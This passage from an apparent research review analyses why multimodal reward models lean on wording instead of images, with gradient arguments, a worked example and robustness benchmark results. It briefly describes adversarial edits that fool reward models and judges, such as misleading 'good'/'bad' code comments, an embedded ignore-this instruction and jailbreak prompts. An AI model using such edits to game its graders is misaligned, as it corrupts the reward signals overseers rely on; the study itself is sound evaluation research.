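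Authorship is one dataset-specific cue. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V's answers received an average rating of 4.70, while those of the weakest of the 12 models received 2.35. A reward model could rank many pairs correctly by recognising which model wrote each answer, but this would stop working when all the answers came from one policy. Such a cue can also transfer badly. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, and it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance.

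Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this cue by usually taking both answers in a pair from the same model. A reward model trained on 317,000 pairs from their data had an overall accuracy of 78.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for one trained on the same amount of VLFeedback data. They also used a newer AI model to rate the answers and gave it a reference answer for each question, so we can't attribute the improvement to matched style alone.

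Some of the drop on new data may come from legitimate cues that stop helping, because a cue only works when the two answers differ in the relevant way. For example, a model that learned from VLFeedback to reject harmful advice can't use that lesson to choose between two harmless captions that disagree about the number of chairs. Its accuracy on such pairs would fall towards 50% unless it used the image, and the cross-dataset results suggest that these models often failed to do so.

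## Why training favours text cues, and how a small edit then reverses the ranking

The failures on edited answers and unfamiliar datasets plausibly arise in three steps. First, the preference data contain a text cue that predicts the label. Second, training strengthens the cue that separates the pairs first, and then does little to teach the model anything else. Third, information about the image affects the score only weakly.

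The evidence for these steps is uneven. Li, Wen and colleagues showed the first step for multimodal preference data, using text-only models that ranked 85% to 99.5% of held-out pairs correctly. The second follows partly from the formula for the loss, but it was tested on text reward models, classifiers and vision-language policies rather than on multimodal reward models. The evidence for the third comes mostly from vision-language models that answer questions, and the evidence from reward models is only indirect.

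### Why the text cue comes first

How much a network relies on a feature depends both on how reliably the feature predicts the label and on how easily the network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built artificial datasets with two features and controlled both properties. In one dataset, the first feature predicted the label 90% of the time, while the second predicted it only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. Nonlinear networks relied on the second feature more than an ideal classifier would, and the bias grew with network depth. An image classifier was similarly biased towards whichever object covered more of the picture.

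A reward model can probably use a text cue more easily than evidence from the image. A remark about buildings in the distance reaches the decoder as words, which a language model has been extensively trained to process. To check whether a person is standing beside a lake, the model has to find the relevant visual tokens, recognise what they show and compare that with the sentence.

*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) similarly proposes that a network given several kinds of input relies mainly on the one it learns from fastest, which may not be the most useful. In a toy example from *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the network learned one input first even though learning the other reduced the training objective more. Neither paper studied reward models.

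### How the loss weights each pair

Once a model has learned one cue, the Bradley-Terry loss gives it little reason to learn a second. If m is the margin, r(chosen) − r(rejected), then the gradient of the loss, which tells the training algorithm how to change the model's weights, is

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) × gradient of m

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which raises the margin. The factor σ(−m) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong ranking. It falls from 0.5 when the scores tie to about 0.01 at a margin of 4.5. Because the factor depends only on the size of the margin, a pair that the model ranks confidently from the wording alone gets as little weight as one that it ranks with the same margin by checking the image.

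*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the consequence in a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight line sufficient, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularisation methods did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. These networks are classifiers, but their loss is the same function as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the classifier's output in place of the margin.

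Ye and colleagues ran a closer experiment with vision-language policies. They used a visual task on which, unlike their geometry problems, training with grey images taught almost nothing. In one version, they added a caption of each training image to the prompt, so the policy could read the answer from the text. The reward was the same, and accuracy during training reached 97% to 99%. When later given only the image, this policy scored 0.120 higher than before training, while a policy trained without captions gained 0.323. Adding captions therefore reduced the gain in visual skill by nearly two-thirds. These policies earned rewards for their own answers and did not rank pairs, so the result supports the general mechanism rather than the Bradley-Terry formula in particular.

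The size of the update also depends on the other factor in the gradient, which is the gradient of m. For the weights of a linear head, this is h(chosen) − h(rejected), the difference between the two hidden states. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that a pair with nearly identical hidden states therefore produces only a weak update, even when the model ranks it wrongly. In text reward models, they found that among pairs with about the same margin, the gradient grew with the distance between the hidden states. The weakest gradients came from reasoning pairs, in which a single error can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

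In many of the pairs that most require the image, the two answers probably have similar hidden states. This is likely for the red-fence and blue-fence answers, which differ by one word. If the training data also contain pairs that differ obviously in style, those pairs will produce larger updates. Xie and colleagues did not test multimodal models, so this part of the argument is an inference.

### A worked example

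The following reward is an illustration with invented weights. No one has measured these values in a real model.

r = −4 × D + 0.5 × M

D is 1 if the answer contains an irrelevant detail and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the answer matches the image and 0 otherwise. In a typical training pair, the chosen answer matches the image and has no irrelevant detail, so it scores 0.5. The rejected answer has an irrelevant detail and does not match the image, so it scores −4. The margin is 4.5, so the factor σ(−4.5) is about 0.011. At the start of training, when both weights were zero, the factor was 0.5, about 45 times as large.

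This pair still pushes the image weight upwards, because the two answers differ in M, but the push is so small that learning nearly stops. If training continued by plain gradient descent with a constant step size, and the two weights kept growing in the same proportion, raising the image weight from 0.5 to 1 would take about 86 times as many steps as reaching 0.5 did. Li, Wen and colleagues made only one pass through their data, but they used AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each update for the size of recent gradients, which would offset part of the slowdown.

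The example assumes that the text cue has a larger weight but does not explain why. Both features separate every pair, so their weights would grow at the same rate if the features were equally easy to extract. Hermann and colleagues found little bias towards the more available feature in linear models, so the text cue's advantage would have to arise mainly in the nonlinear network that feeds the head.

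The table shows what happens to the pair when the irrelevant detail changes place.

| Edit | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Margin | Probability of the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | 99% |
| detail removed from the wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| detail added to the correct answer too | −3.5 | −4 | 0.5 | 62% |
| detail moved from the wrong answer to the correct one | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 3% |

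Moving the detail reverses the ranking, even though the correct answer is still the one that matches the image. The two milder edits leave the correct answer ahead by so little that almost any other cue in the wording could reverse the ranking.

The same reward changes little when an edit makes an accurate answer false. Changing "red" to "blue" changes M from 1 to 0 and lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, one-eighth of the change that the irrelevant detail produces. The accurate version still scores higher, so the reward would have perfect pairwise accuracy on a test containing only such pairs. But it can rank answers wrongly when they also differ in other ways. An accurate answer with an irrelevant detail scores −3.5, while a false answer without one scores 0.

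Li, Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reward models. They inserted small errors into copies of captions drawn from pools of candidates. Every scorer ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap between their scores was only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a pool, and the captions that the scorers selected from 16 candidates mentioned objects missing from the image about as often as the policy's default output did. Several of these scorers had been trained on captions with deliberately inserted errors, which is more relevant training than most reward models get.

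### How the rejected answers shape the reward

The gradient argument concerns training that slows down before the model has learned everything useful. Li, Fan and colleagues also worked out what the best possible score would be if training could reach it. For an idealised version of their loss, it is

best score = (1/β) × log(p / q) + constant

Here p is how common an answer is among the chosen answers for a given image and question, q is how common it is among the rejected ones, and β is a fixed scaling factor (unrelated to the β that limits how far a policy can move). The score measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen group than of the rejected one. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the score only to the extent that true answers are more common among the chosen ones. The same applies to length, style and authorship.

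Suppose an irrelevant detail appears in 2% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, independently of everything else, and β is 1. An answer with the detail gets log(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0, from this feature. An answer without it gets log(0.98/0.60), or about +0.5. The detail therefore lowers an answer's score by about 3.5 points, whatever the image shows. In POVID, any GPT-4V phrasing habit that was less common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones would lower the score in the same way.

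Accuracy also differs between the two groups in POVID, so the best possible score would depend on the image too. The formula does not explain why a trained model would neglect the image. The explanation would have to be either the argument about gradients or some difficulty in extracting information from the image.

The result assumes that the model can represent any scoring function and that the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws. Standard training compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas Li, Fan and colleagues compared each chosen answer in a batch of eight pairs with all eight rejected ones. Their formula covers the comparisons between answers to different prompts, which make up seven-eighths of the total.

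A second result, for a linear head on a frozen model, is closer to practice. With a simple penalty on large weights, the head's best weights are proportional to an average of the differences between chosen and rejected hidden states. Each difference counts in proportion to the probability that the head still ranks the pair wrongly, which is the factor σ(−m) again, with the margin scaled by β. Changing how the rejected answers are made changes these differences, so it can change what the head rewards.

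Three experiments support this. The first used the reward model mentioned earlier, which learned to recognise human writing because it was trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where both answers in each pair come from models, evidently because the answer that resembled human writing was more often the worse one. When this reward model chose among 16 captions, its choices mentioned absent objects more often than random choices did in all four comparisons, for example in 42.2% of captions against 37.0%. Model-written text did not itself cause the problem, since a reward model trained on chosen captions written by the policy and rejected captions that were altered copies of them scored 68.9% on the same benchmark.

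In the second experiment, the rejected caption was a real caption of a different image. The theory predicts that this teaches the model to match topics. Accurate and inaccurate captions are about equally common in the two groups, so accuracy cancels out of the ratio. A caption about a horse and a red fence would beat one about a kitchen, but it would score the same as a caption about a horse and a blue fence.

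Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter model on such pairs. It reached 99% accuracy on pairs of this kind but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The untrained model, which ranked answers by the probability it assigned them, scored 56.3%. Training therefore brought no benefit on the benchmark, though the gap is too small to show that it did harm. The trained model must have used the image, because both captions were real and the text alone gives little sign of which one belongs to the picture. A reward model can depend heavily on the image and still fail to check the details of an answer.

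The third experiment compared two heads trained on different subsets of the same edited captions, in which a small change had made each rejected caption false. Li, Fan and colleagues divided the pairs using CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. One head learned from edits that barely changed the CLIP score, and the other from edits that lowered it the most. They effectively tied on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3% respectively. On VL-RewardBench, the head trained on large CLIP drops scored higher on hallucination pairs, at 78.4% against 72.0%, but lower on reasoning pairs, at 56.8% against 63.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model and fewer pairs, the head trained on large drops was again better on hallucination, by 4.4 points.

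It is less clear what distinguished the two sets of edits. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs the edit came after that limit, and the edits that CLIP missed came from this group. The split may therefore reflect where the edit occurred as much as how visible the error was. Either way, the two reward models had learned noticeably different things despite having nearly the same benchmark score.

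Which shortcut a reward model learns can evidently depend on the base model as well as on the training pairs. Heads trained on the same kinds of edited captions gave higher scores to shorter answers on a 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length) and to longer ones on an 8-billion-parameter model (+0.44). On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, where length is a strong cue, the final heads scored 99.8% and 18.7% respectively.

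### How much of the image reaches the score

Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the preference for text partly to an imbalance of information. They argue that patterns in the text are easier to learn because an answer contains only a few sentences, while an image contains a vast amount of detail about shapes, textures and backgrounds. They draw on *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied models such as CLIP that learn to match images with captions. A caption mentions only part of what an image shows, and the image encoder has no information about which part, so it does best by representing what captions usually mention, which is mostly objects. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by changing how many attributes the captions mentioned while keeping the images the same. They concluded that the imbalance causes both the bias towards objects and the separation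 between image and text representations in these models.

This could explain why an encoder might represent a fence better than the fence's colour, but it does not show that a reward model will favour text. A reward model receives the whole answer, which specifies what to look for in the image, so it does not have to predict what a caption will mention, as the encoder does. Schrodi and colleagues also found that models with less bias towards objects were not necessarily better at recognising attributes.

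Li, Wen and colleagues tested their explanation by giving the reward model more visual detail. Their model cuts an image into sub-images, up to six in the main experiments, and encodes each one. Raising this limit left in-distribution accuracy about the same. For the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, out-of-distribution accuracy generally rose and reliance on text, as measured by SFD, fell. The model trained on VLFeedback, which already generalised better, did not show this overall improvement. The gains were small, and SFD barely changed between six and 12 sub-images.

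Making visual features more accessible reduced reliance on text, which fits the explanation. The size of the reduction suggests that a shortage of visual detail is not the main problem. In-distribution accuracy stayed stable, which is also consistent with the gradient argument, since the text already separates nearly all of those pairs.

Information can also become harder to use after it has entered the decoder. Li, Fan and colleagues attached linear heads at different depths of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, a head six layers below the top scored 77.4%, while one on the last layer, where most scalar reward models attach theirs, scored 70.0%. Some information that helps detect hallucinations was therefore easier for a linear head to use at the lower layer. This evidence comes from a reward model, but it is indirect because the useful information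 may have come partly from the text. Training the decoder, as Li, Wen and colleagues did, could also bring more of that information to the last layer.

Reward models for generated images have a related weakness. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) compared several and found that none of the existing models trained on human preferences was strong at both predicting preferences and reasoning about images. These models judge an image against a prompt, so the finding does not directly apply to models that judge answers.

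The most direct evidence of lost image information comes from general vision-language models. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the questions. In a check on one model, blurring the whole image instead reduced the share of such questions from 42% to 6%.

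Zhang then tested whether the vision encoders' output contained information about the blur. On 83 questions where one of the models had hardly reacted, a simple linear classifier used each encoder's output to tell blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, depending on the model. Blurring changed the model's most probable token on only 2% to 11% of the same questions. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the blur that mostly did not affect the answer.

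The gap between those two ranges is less significant than it looks, because the classifier would be right half the time by guessing and the questions were ones on which a model had already shown little reaction. Detecting blur is also easier than representing the specific fact a question asks about. A stable answer can still be correct, because the rest of the image may be enough to answer the question. On one benchmark, a model made errors on 10.5% of the questions where it was least sensitive to the blur and on none where it was most sensitive. On another, the error rates were 15% where sensitivity was lowest and 25% where it was highest. Zhang tested no reward models and did not determine where in the language model the information is lost.

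*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that expectations from the text can override visual evidence that a model has recognised correctly. Models were asked to fill in a missing word in a sentence about an image. In one example, the text suggests that women on a beach are playing volleyball, but the image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. When four models saw the image but kept the wrong word they had chosen without it, they correctly confirmed that the right activity or object was present 64% to 93% of the time, and identified the relationships in the picture 74% to 89% of the time. But they rejected false relationships, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time.

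A simpler explanation could be that the models tended to say "yes". The correct answer was "yes" to the questions about what was present and "no" to the questions about false relationships, so a model with that tendency would produce much the same pattern without recognising very much. Under either explanation, the low rate of rejection is the more worrying figure for a reward model, because it needs to give a low score to a plausible statement that the image contradicts.

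## How much rewording changes scores when it is measured systematically

Li, Wen and colleagues edited only one pair of answers, so their stress test does not measure how often such edits reverse a ranking. Other researchers have applied well-defined edits to whole benchmarks, but mostly with text-only reward models, which score answers to prompts without images. For models that see images, researchers have measured the effects of changing the question or task instruction, padding an answer, and changing the order of two answers. None of these studies paraphrased the answers given to a scalar multimodal reward model, which would be the most direct test of Li, Wen and colleagues' claim.

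### Rewording the prompt and the answers together

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench, a widely used text-only test, in 28 ways. It compared the accuracy of seven open scalar reward models and three open judges before and after each edit, and also tested GPT-4o as a judge.

In one of their examples, the prompt is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark," while the rejected answer lists three instead of two (sharks, whales and dolphins). In the paraphrased version, the prompt is to name two species that inhabit the sea, and the chosen answer becomes "Shark and dolphin." The rejected answer now describes the ocean as home to a variety of creatures before listing the same three, so the chosen answer is still clearly better.

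Some edits preserve meaning by design, such as adding spaces around punctuation marks or changing the layout of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Paraphrasing, and translation into Spanish and back, should also preserve meaning, but a model does the rewriting and can make mistakes. Other edits should preserve only which answer is better. Typing errors and deleted words make both answers worse, and a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to bypass a model's safety rules, changes the request. Even quotation marks around an answer could justify a lower score for style, so Wu and colleagues mainly measured rankings rather than raw scores.

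Fifteen of the edits change the prompt and both answers, eight change only the prompt, and five change only the answers. The table shows some of these edits and how much each one changes pairwise accuracy, in percentage points.

| Edit | Text changed | Range over ten open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | prompt and answers | −2.1 to +3.6 | −1 |
| One word deleted from each text | prompt and answers | −4.4 to +0.7 | −3 |
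| Paraphrase | prompt and answers | −15.6 to −7.9 | −7 |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | prompt and answers | −20.7 to −5.2 | −15 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | prompt and answers | −39.0 to −19.8 | −9 |
| Chosen answer pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | prompt | −42.8 to −2.7 | −2 |
| Final-answer formats swapped (mathematics) | answers | −22.6 to +0.9 | −19 |
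| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | answers | −19.5 to +22.0 | −2 |
| Comment "bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | answers | −86.0 to −34.8 | −30 |

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of all ten open models, by 12.1 points on average. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, fell from 90.5% to 75.0%, so its error rate more than doubled. Even the two judges with 70 billion parameters lost 9.8 and 14.9 points. In one pair, changing a few words without changing the meaning made Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 switch to the other answer.

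Deleting a word did much less harm than paraphrasing, even though deletion damages the text and a good paraphrase does not. This is probably because a paraphrase changes far more of the wording. Paraphrasing may also make the two answers more alike, because the same language model rewrites both in its own style. That would remove any stylistic differences the reward model had relied on. Some of these would be shortcuts, but others, such as clarity, would be good reasons to prefer an answer.

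The look-alike letters probably expose a different weakness from a preference for particular wording. A reader cannot see the change, but the computer receives different character codes, so the open models may have been unable to read much of the text. Their accuracy fell to between 51% and 63%, close to guessing.

High accuracy before editing also did not reliably predict high accuracy afterwards. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

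### Moving a cue from one answer to the other

The closest parallel to the POVID stress test is the format swap. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the result is in a box in every correct answer and under a heading in every wrong one. A model could therefore rank all of these pairs correctly from the layout alone. Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts without changing the mathematics. In one pair, this moved the box from the correct answer, 76 degrees, to the wrong answer, 90 degrees.

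Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 72.7% on these pairs. The scalar models' scores generally fell for correct answers and rose for wrong ones, as one would expect if the box itself earned reward. But most rankings stayed the same after the swap, and internlm2-20b-reward became 0.9 points more accurate, so a cue can separate every pair in a test without determining how a model ranks them.

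Wu and colleagues attribute the change to overfitting, meaning that the reward models had learned these particular formats too closely. But GPT-4o, which was only prompted to act as a judge, lost 19 points, about as much as the worst-affected reward models. Some of the preference for boxed answers may therefore come from general language-model training, where a boxed result often marks a finished solution.

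The programming comments show why it matters whether an edit treats both answers alike. When every line of both programs had the comment "bad", the accuracy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96.3% to 90.2%. When the correct program's lines had the comment "bad" and the wrong program's had "good", its accuracy fell to 10.4%. With these opposite comments, eight of the ten open models ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly. The comments don't change what either program does, but they are unusually explicit judgments of the code, so this result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary rewording.

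Making the same edit to both answers can hide a bias, because both scores shift by the same amount and the shift cancels in the comparison. Editing one answer at a time exposes the bias. Most of the edits in *reWordBench*, including the paraphrases, are made to both answers, so small accuracy losses don't show that a model's scores are independent of wording.

### A statistical test for falling confidence

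Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measured confidence instead of accuracy. They defined confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer is better. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the ranking correct, so accuracy would miss it. The method compares each pair's confidence before and after an edit, then calculates

effect size = average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the changes

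To check whether the fall could be due to chance, the test randomly reverses the signs of the changes many times. If an edit had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, so the results after these reversals should be similar to the observed one.

Suppose confidence falls by 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on four pairs and rises by 0.05 on a fifth. The average fall is 0.12 and the effect size is about 0.89. Of the 32 ways to assign signs to these five changes, three give an average fall of at least 0.12, so the p-value is 3/32, or about 0.09. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so these five pairs are too few to rule out chance, even though the effect is large.

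Zang and colleagues applied this test to 26 text-only models and ten edits, using pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark. So many tests would produce some false alarms, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. They kept edits to the prompt separate from edits to the answers. The table counts the models whose confidence fell significantly on the chat questions.

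| Edit | Text changed | Models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | prompt | 2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | prompt | 3 |
| Irrelevant username added | prompt | 12 |
| Irrelevant web link added | prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | prompt | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | answers | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | answers | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | answers | 20 |
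| Translation into another language | answers | 22 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown together | answers | 11 |

Across all ten edits, changes to the answers caused a significant fall in 51% of tests, against 32% for changes to the prompt. Zang and colleagues conclude that changing the answers is riskier, but two answer edits, synonyms and translation, account for the whole difference. The other three caused a significant fall in 31% of tests. The models were considerably more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where the better answer depends more on judgement.

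The counts are only a rough guide to severity. An effect size of 0.109 was significant for one model, while 0.192 was not significant for another, perhaps because the correction does not apply the same threshold to every test. A tiny but very consistent fall in confidence can also produce a large effect size, because the average change is divided by the standard deviation. The test detects only an average fall, so it can miss instability. If an edit raised confidence on half the pairs and lowered it equally on the rest, the average change would be zero however many rankings changed.

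This may help explain why the two studies got different results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. It lost 14.5 points of accuracy when Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompt and answers, and 11 to 19 points when they added typing errors, depending on the kind of error. In *Reward Auditor*, none of the ten edits significantly lowered its confidence. The studies also used different questions and edited different parts of the text, so both results could be right. A model can evidently pass one robustness test and do badly on another that looks similar.

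Zang and colleagues also tested whether their risk measure predicts problems in training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on ordinary data and another on data with edited prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on edited data tended to do against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to make it look stronger than it would be across all 26.

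### Rewording instructions for models that see images

The largest measurement for models with visual input comes from robotics. Here the model receives a task instruction and a visual record of a robot's attempt, and estimates how much progress the robot made instead of scoring a written answer. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's behaviour fixed and paraphrased only the instruction. Their benchmark contains 2,390 attempts by real robots, each with a correct progress label, and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per attempt. The paraphrases change individual words, change the sentence structure, or restate the action or goal.

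A paraphrase could substantially change the progress score and even change the judgement from failure to success. Jeung and colleagues describe the problem as widespread and severe in both proprietary and open vision-language models. It worsened as the paraphrases differed more from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Dedicated reward models, trained on robots' recorded behaviour, were substantially more stable.

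This stability is encouraging, but it does not by itself show that the dedicated models understood the instructions better. A model that ignored the instruction and scored only how purposefully the robot moved would give the same score to every paraphrase, and even to an instruction that named the wrong object. To distinguish understanding from ignoring the instruction, the test also needs instructions that differ slightly in wording but ask for something else, just as a test of answers needs edits that change the facts as well as edits that preserve the meaning.

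*GridWM-Judge* (2026) describes a similar problem in simple simulated worlds, where vision-language judges decide whether an agent completed its task. Harmless changes to the wording, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn can alter their verdicts. The paper suggests that the judges may be poor at tracking how each action changes the state of the world. If so, they would be using the images but failing to track what happened.

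### Longer answers, answer order and added descriptions

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) measured how padding affects judgments of answers about images, although it tested prompted judges and not scalar reward models. The study added redundant sentences to 200 answers without changing their content. Five judges then chose between the original and the longer version, with each pair shown in both orders. Judges should prefer the original, since padding makes an answer worse, but some strongly favoured the padded version.

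In a separate test on 200 examples, the same judges compared two good answers, then compared them again in the opposite order. Their consistency varied widely, but they were more vulnerable to padding than to order. The order test is harder to pass because two good answers can be so close in quality that a slight bias decides between them, whereas a padded answer offers nothing extra to justify choosing it.

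The result on padding seems to conflict with *Reward Auditor*, where longer answers significantly lowered the confidence of only four models. But Zang and colleagues lengthened both answers in a pair, so a simple preference for length would largely cancel out. Lee and colleagues lengthened only one, so that preference could decide the outcome. Their test is closer to best-of-N selection, where a padded answer competes directly with concise ones.

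Lee and colleagues also changed the question, by adding an accurate description of the image to it. The image and answer stayed the same, so the score should have stayed the same too. They measured stability on a scale where 1 means no change:

stability = 1 − |new score − old score| / largest possible change

The models' average stability was 0.856. For an answer that starts at 8 on the ten-point scale, that means a change of about one point, because its score can fall by at most seven. Some of this movement was random, because the judges' scores also varied when they evaluated the same input again. The variance between runs averaged 0.8. If that figure is in squared score points, two runs on an unchanged input would typically differ by about one point, which is as much as the description appeared to change the score.

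LLaVA-Critic-7B, the smaller version of Xiong and colleagues' judge, gives a clearer measurement because its scores hardly varied between runs. Its stability with the added description was 0.824, equivalent to a change of about 1.2 points for an answer that starts at 8, so the description had a real effect on this judge.

In one example, the image shows a travel bag that attaches to luggage, and the answer wrongly identifies it as a laptop or tablet bag. With the original question, the judge assessed the answer appropriately. When the question also included a description that mentioned the bag's flat, rectangular shape, the judge accepted the answer and cited the description as support. The description was true but left out the bag's purpose, and the judge apparently relied on it instead of the image.

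### Checking that a paraphrase means the same thing

All these measurements depend on the edited text keeping its meaning, or at least on the better answer staying better. If an edit makes the chosen answer wrong, the test will count a reward model as failing when it correctly ranks the other answer higher.

Wu and colleagues instructed Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each text without changing its meaning. For translation, speech transcription and word deletion, they used a sentence encoder to convert the original and edited texts into vectors, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They also inspected some results by hand and found them reasonable, but they acknowledge that they could not guarantee equal meaning.

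A similarity score of this kind is a weak check on facts. It mostly reflects whether two texts discuss the same things in similar ways, as "a brown horse beside a red fence" and "a brown horse beside a blue fence" do. Some of the published examples contain visible errors. When the ocean-animals answer went through speech synthesis and transcription, "Dolphin and shark" became "Dolphin in Shark," which no longer clearly names two animals. In the rejected answer, "sharks" became "sharps."

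To estimate the size of the resulting error, suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and is unaffected by wording, so any drop in its measured accuracy is error, not fragility. If an edit accidentally reverses which answer is better in 10% of pairs, measured accuracy on those pairs falls from 90% to 10%, and overall accuracy falls by eight points. If the edit instead makes the two answers equally good in those pairs, accuracy on them falls to 50%, and overall accuracy falls by four points.

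The same calculation gives a rough limit on how much of the drop after paraphrasing could come from bad paraphrases. The ten open models averaged 87.3% before paraphrasing and lost 12.1 points. If the models were not fragile at all, the paraphrases would have had to reverse the correct ranking in about 16% of pairs, or erase the difference between the answers in about 32%, to cause that loss. A capable paraphrasing model seems unlikely to reverse that many rankings. Erasing that many differences is somewhat more plausible, because rewriting both answers in one style can remove real differences in writing quality. Bad paraphrases therefore probably explain some of the loss, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

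Rewording may affect scores on safety questions more than on others. A scalar model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way lost 5.0 points on ordinary chat and 11.8 points on safety when the text was paraphrased. The paraphrasing model, which has safety training of its own, may have softened some harmful answers or refused to rewrite them, which would make the rejected answers less objectionable and the ranking less clear. Wu and colleagues did not report checking for this.

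The most damaging edits in *Reward Auditor* may also have changed the meaning of the answers. Zang and colleagues first describe all their edits to answers as stylistic changes that preserve meaning, but later say that synonym replacement and translation alter the answer's "semantic core". If the meaning did change, some of the drop in the models' confidence was justified. But mistranslation can't easily explain the whole pattern. Translation combined with expansion and Markdown affected 11 models, half as many as translation alone, even though it should have introduced similar errors.

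Images make it harder to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because whether two descriptions are equivalent can depend on the scene. "Crimson" may pass as a synonym for "red" when only the sentences are compared, yet be wrong for an orange-red fence. "Pick up the cup" usually means the same as "pick up the mug", unless the table holds one of each. Someone checking a paraphrase therefore needs to look at the image as well as both versions of the text. A sounder method would be to have people compare the edited answers without seeing the original label, and to keep only the pairs where their choice matches that label.

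### Brittleness without an image to ignore

The text-only reward models in *reWordBench* lost 8 to 16 points on paraphrased inputs, so this kind of failure does not require ignoring an image. If multimodal reward models fail in the same way, part of the cause may be something they share with text-only models.

One possible explanation for why reward models neglect the image is that they score the answer too much in isolation. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports that removing the problem statement had little effect on the scores of leading text reward models, while changing the numbers in a solution or disrupting its reasoning had a large effect. The scores depended mostly on whether the solution was internally consistent, and little on the problem it was supposed to solve. Li, Wen and colleagues found much the same when they removed images. In both cases, the answer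 alone was nearly enough to produce the score.

This would fit the training-data explanation, since a pattern of wording can predict the label whether or not the question includes a picture. Scores may also change for more ordinary reasons: a model may be unable to read altered characters, understand one language less well than another, or give different scores on different runs. Improving its use of the image would not fix any of these problems.

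We can't tell from these studies how much of the fragility of multimodal reward models comes from neglecting the image. None of them applied the same edits to comparable text-only and multimodal models. The 12-point average loss in *reWordBench* and the score changes in *MM-JudgeBias* were measured on different scales, with different inputs and types of model, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The image stays the same when the wording changes, so a multimodal model that used it well should be more stable than its text-only counterpart, at least on questions about what the image shows.

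Researchers could make that comparison with Li, Wen and colleagues' paired multimodal and text-only models. They would paraphrase only the answers in the held-out pairs, check each paraphrase against the photograph, and score the results with both models. If both models lost the same amount of accuracy, the image would not be making the multimodal model any more robust to rewording. If the multimodal model lost much less, it would be using the image more than its accuracy on the original pairs suggests.

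## Tests that show whether a score depends on the image

A reward model that ignored the image could still pass every rewording test, so passing them can't show that the score depends on the image. A useful test also has to change the image or the answer in a way that makes the answer more or less accurate, then check that the score moves in the right direction.

### Stable answers without the image

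The clearest measurements come from medical vision-language models, which answer questions rather than score answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (*PSF-Med*, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases of them. GPT-5-mini screened the paraphrases, keeping only those that should have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for any X-ray. A model "flips" on a question if at least one paraphrase changes its answer. For three models, they also replaced the X-ray with a uniform grey image and with another patient's X-ray. The table covers 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present.

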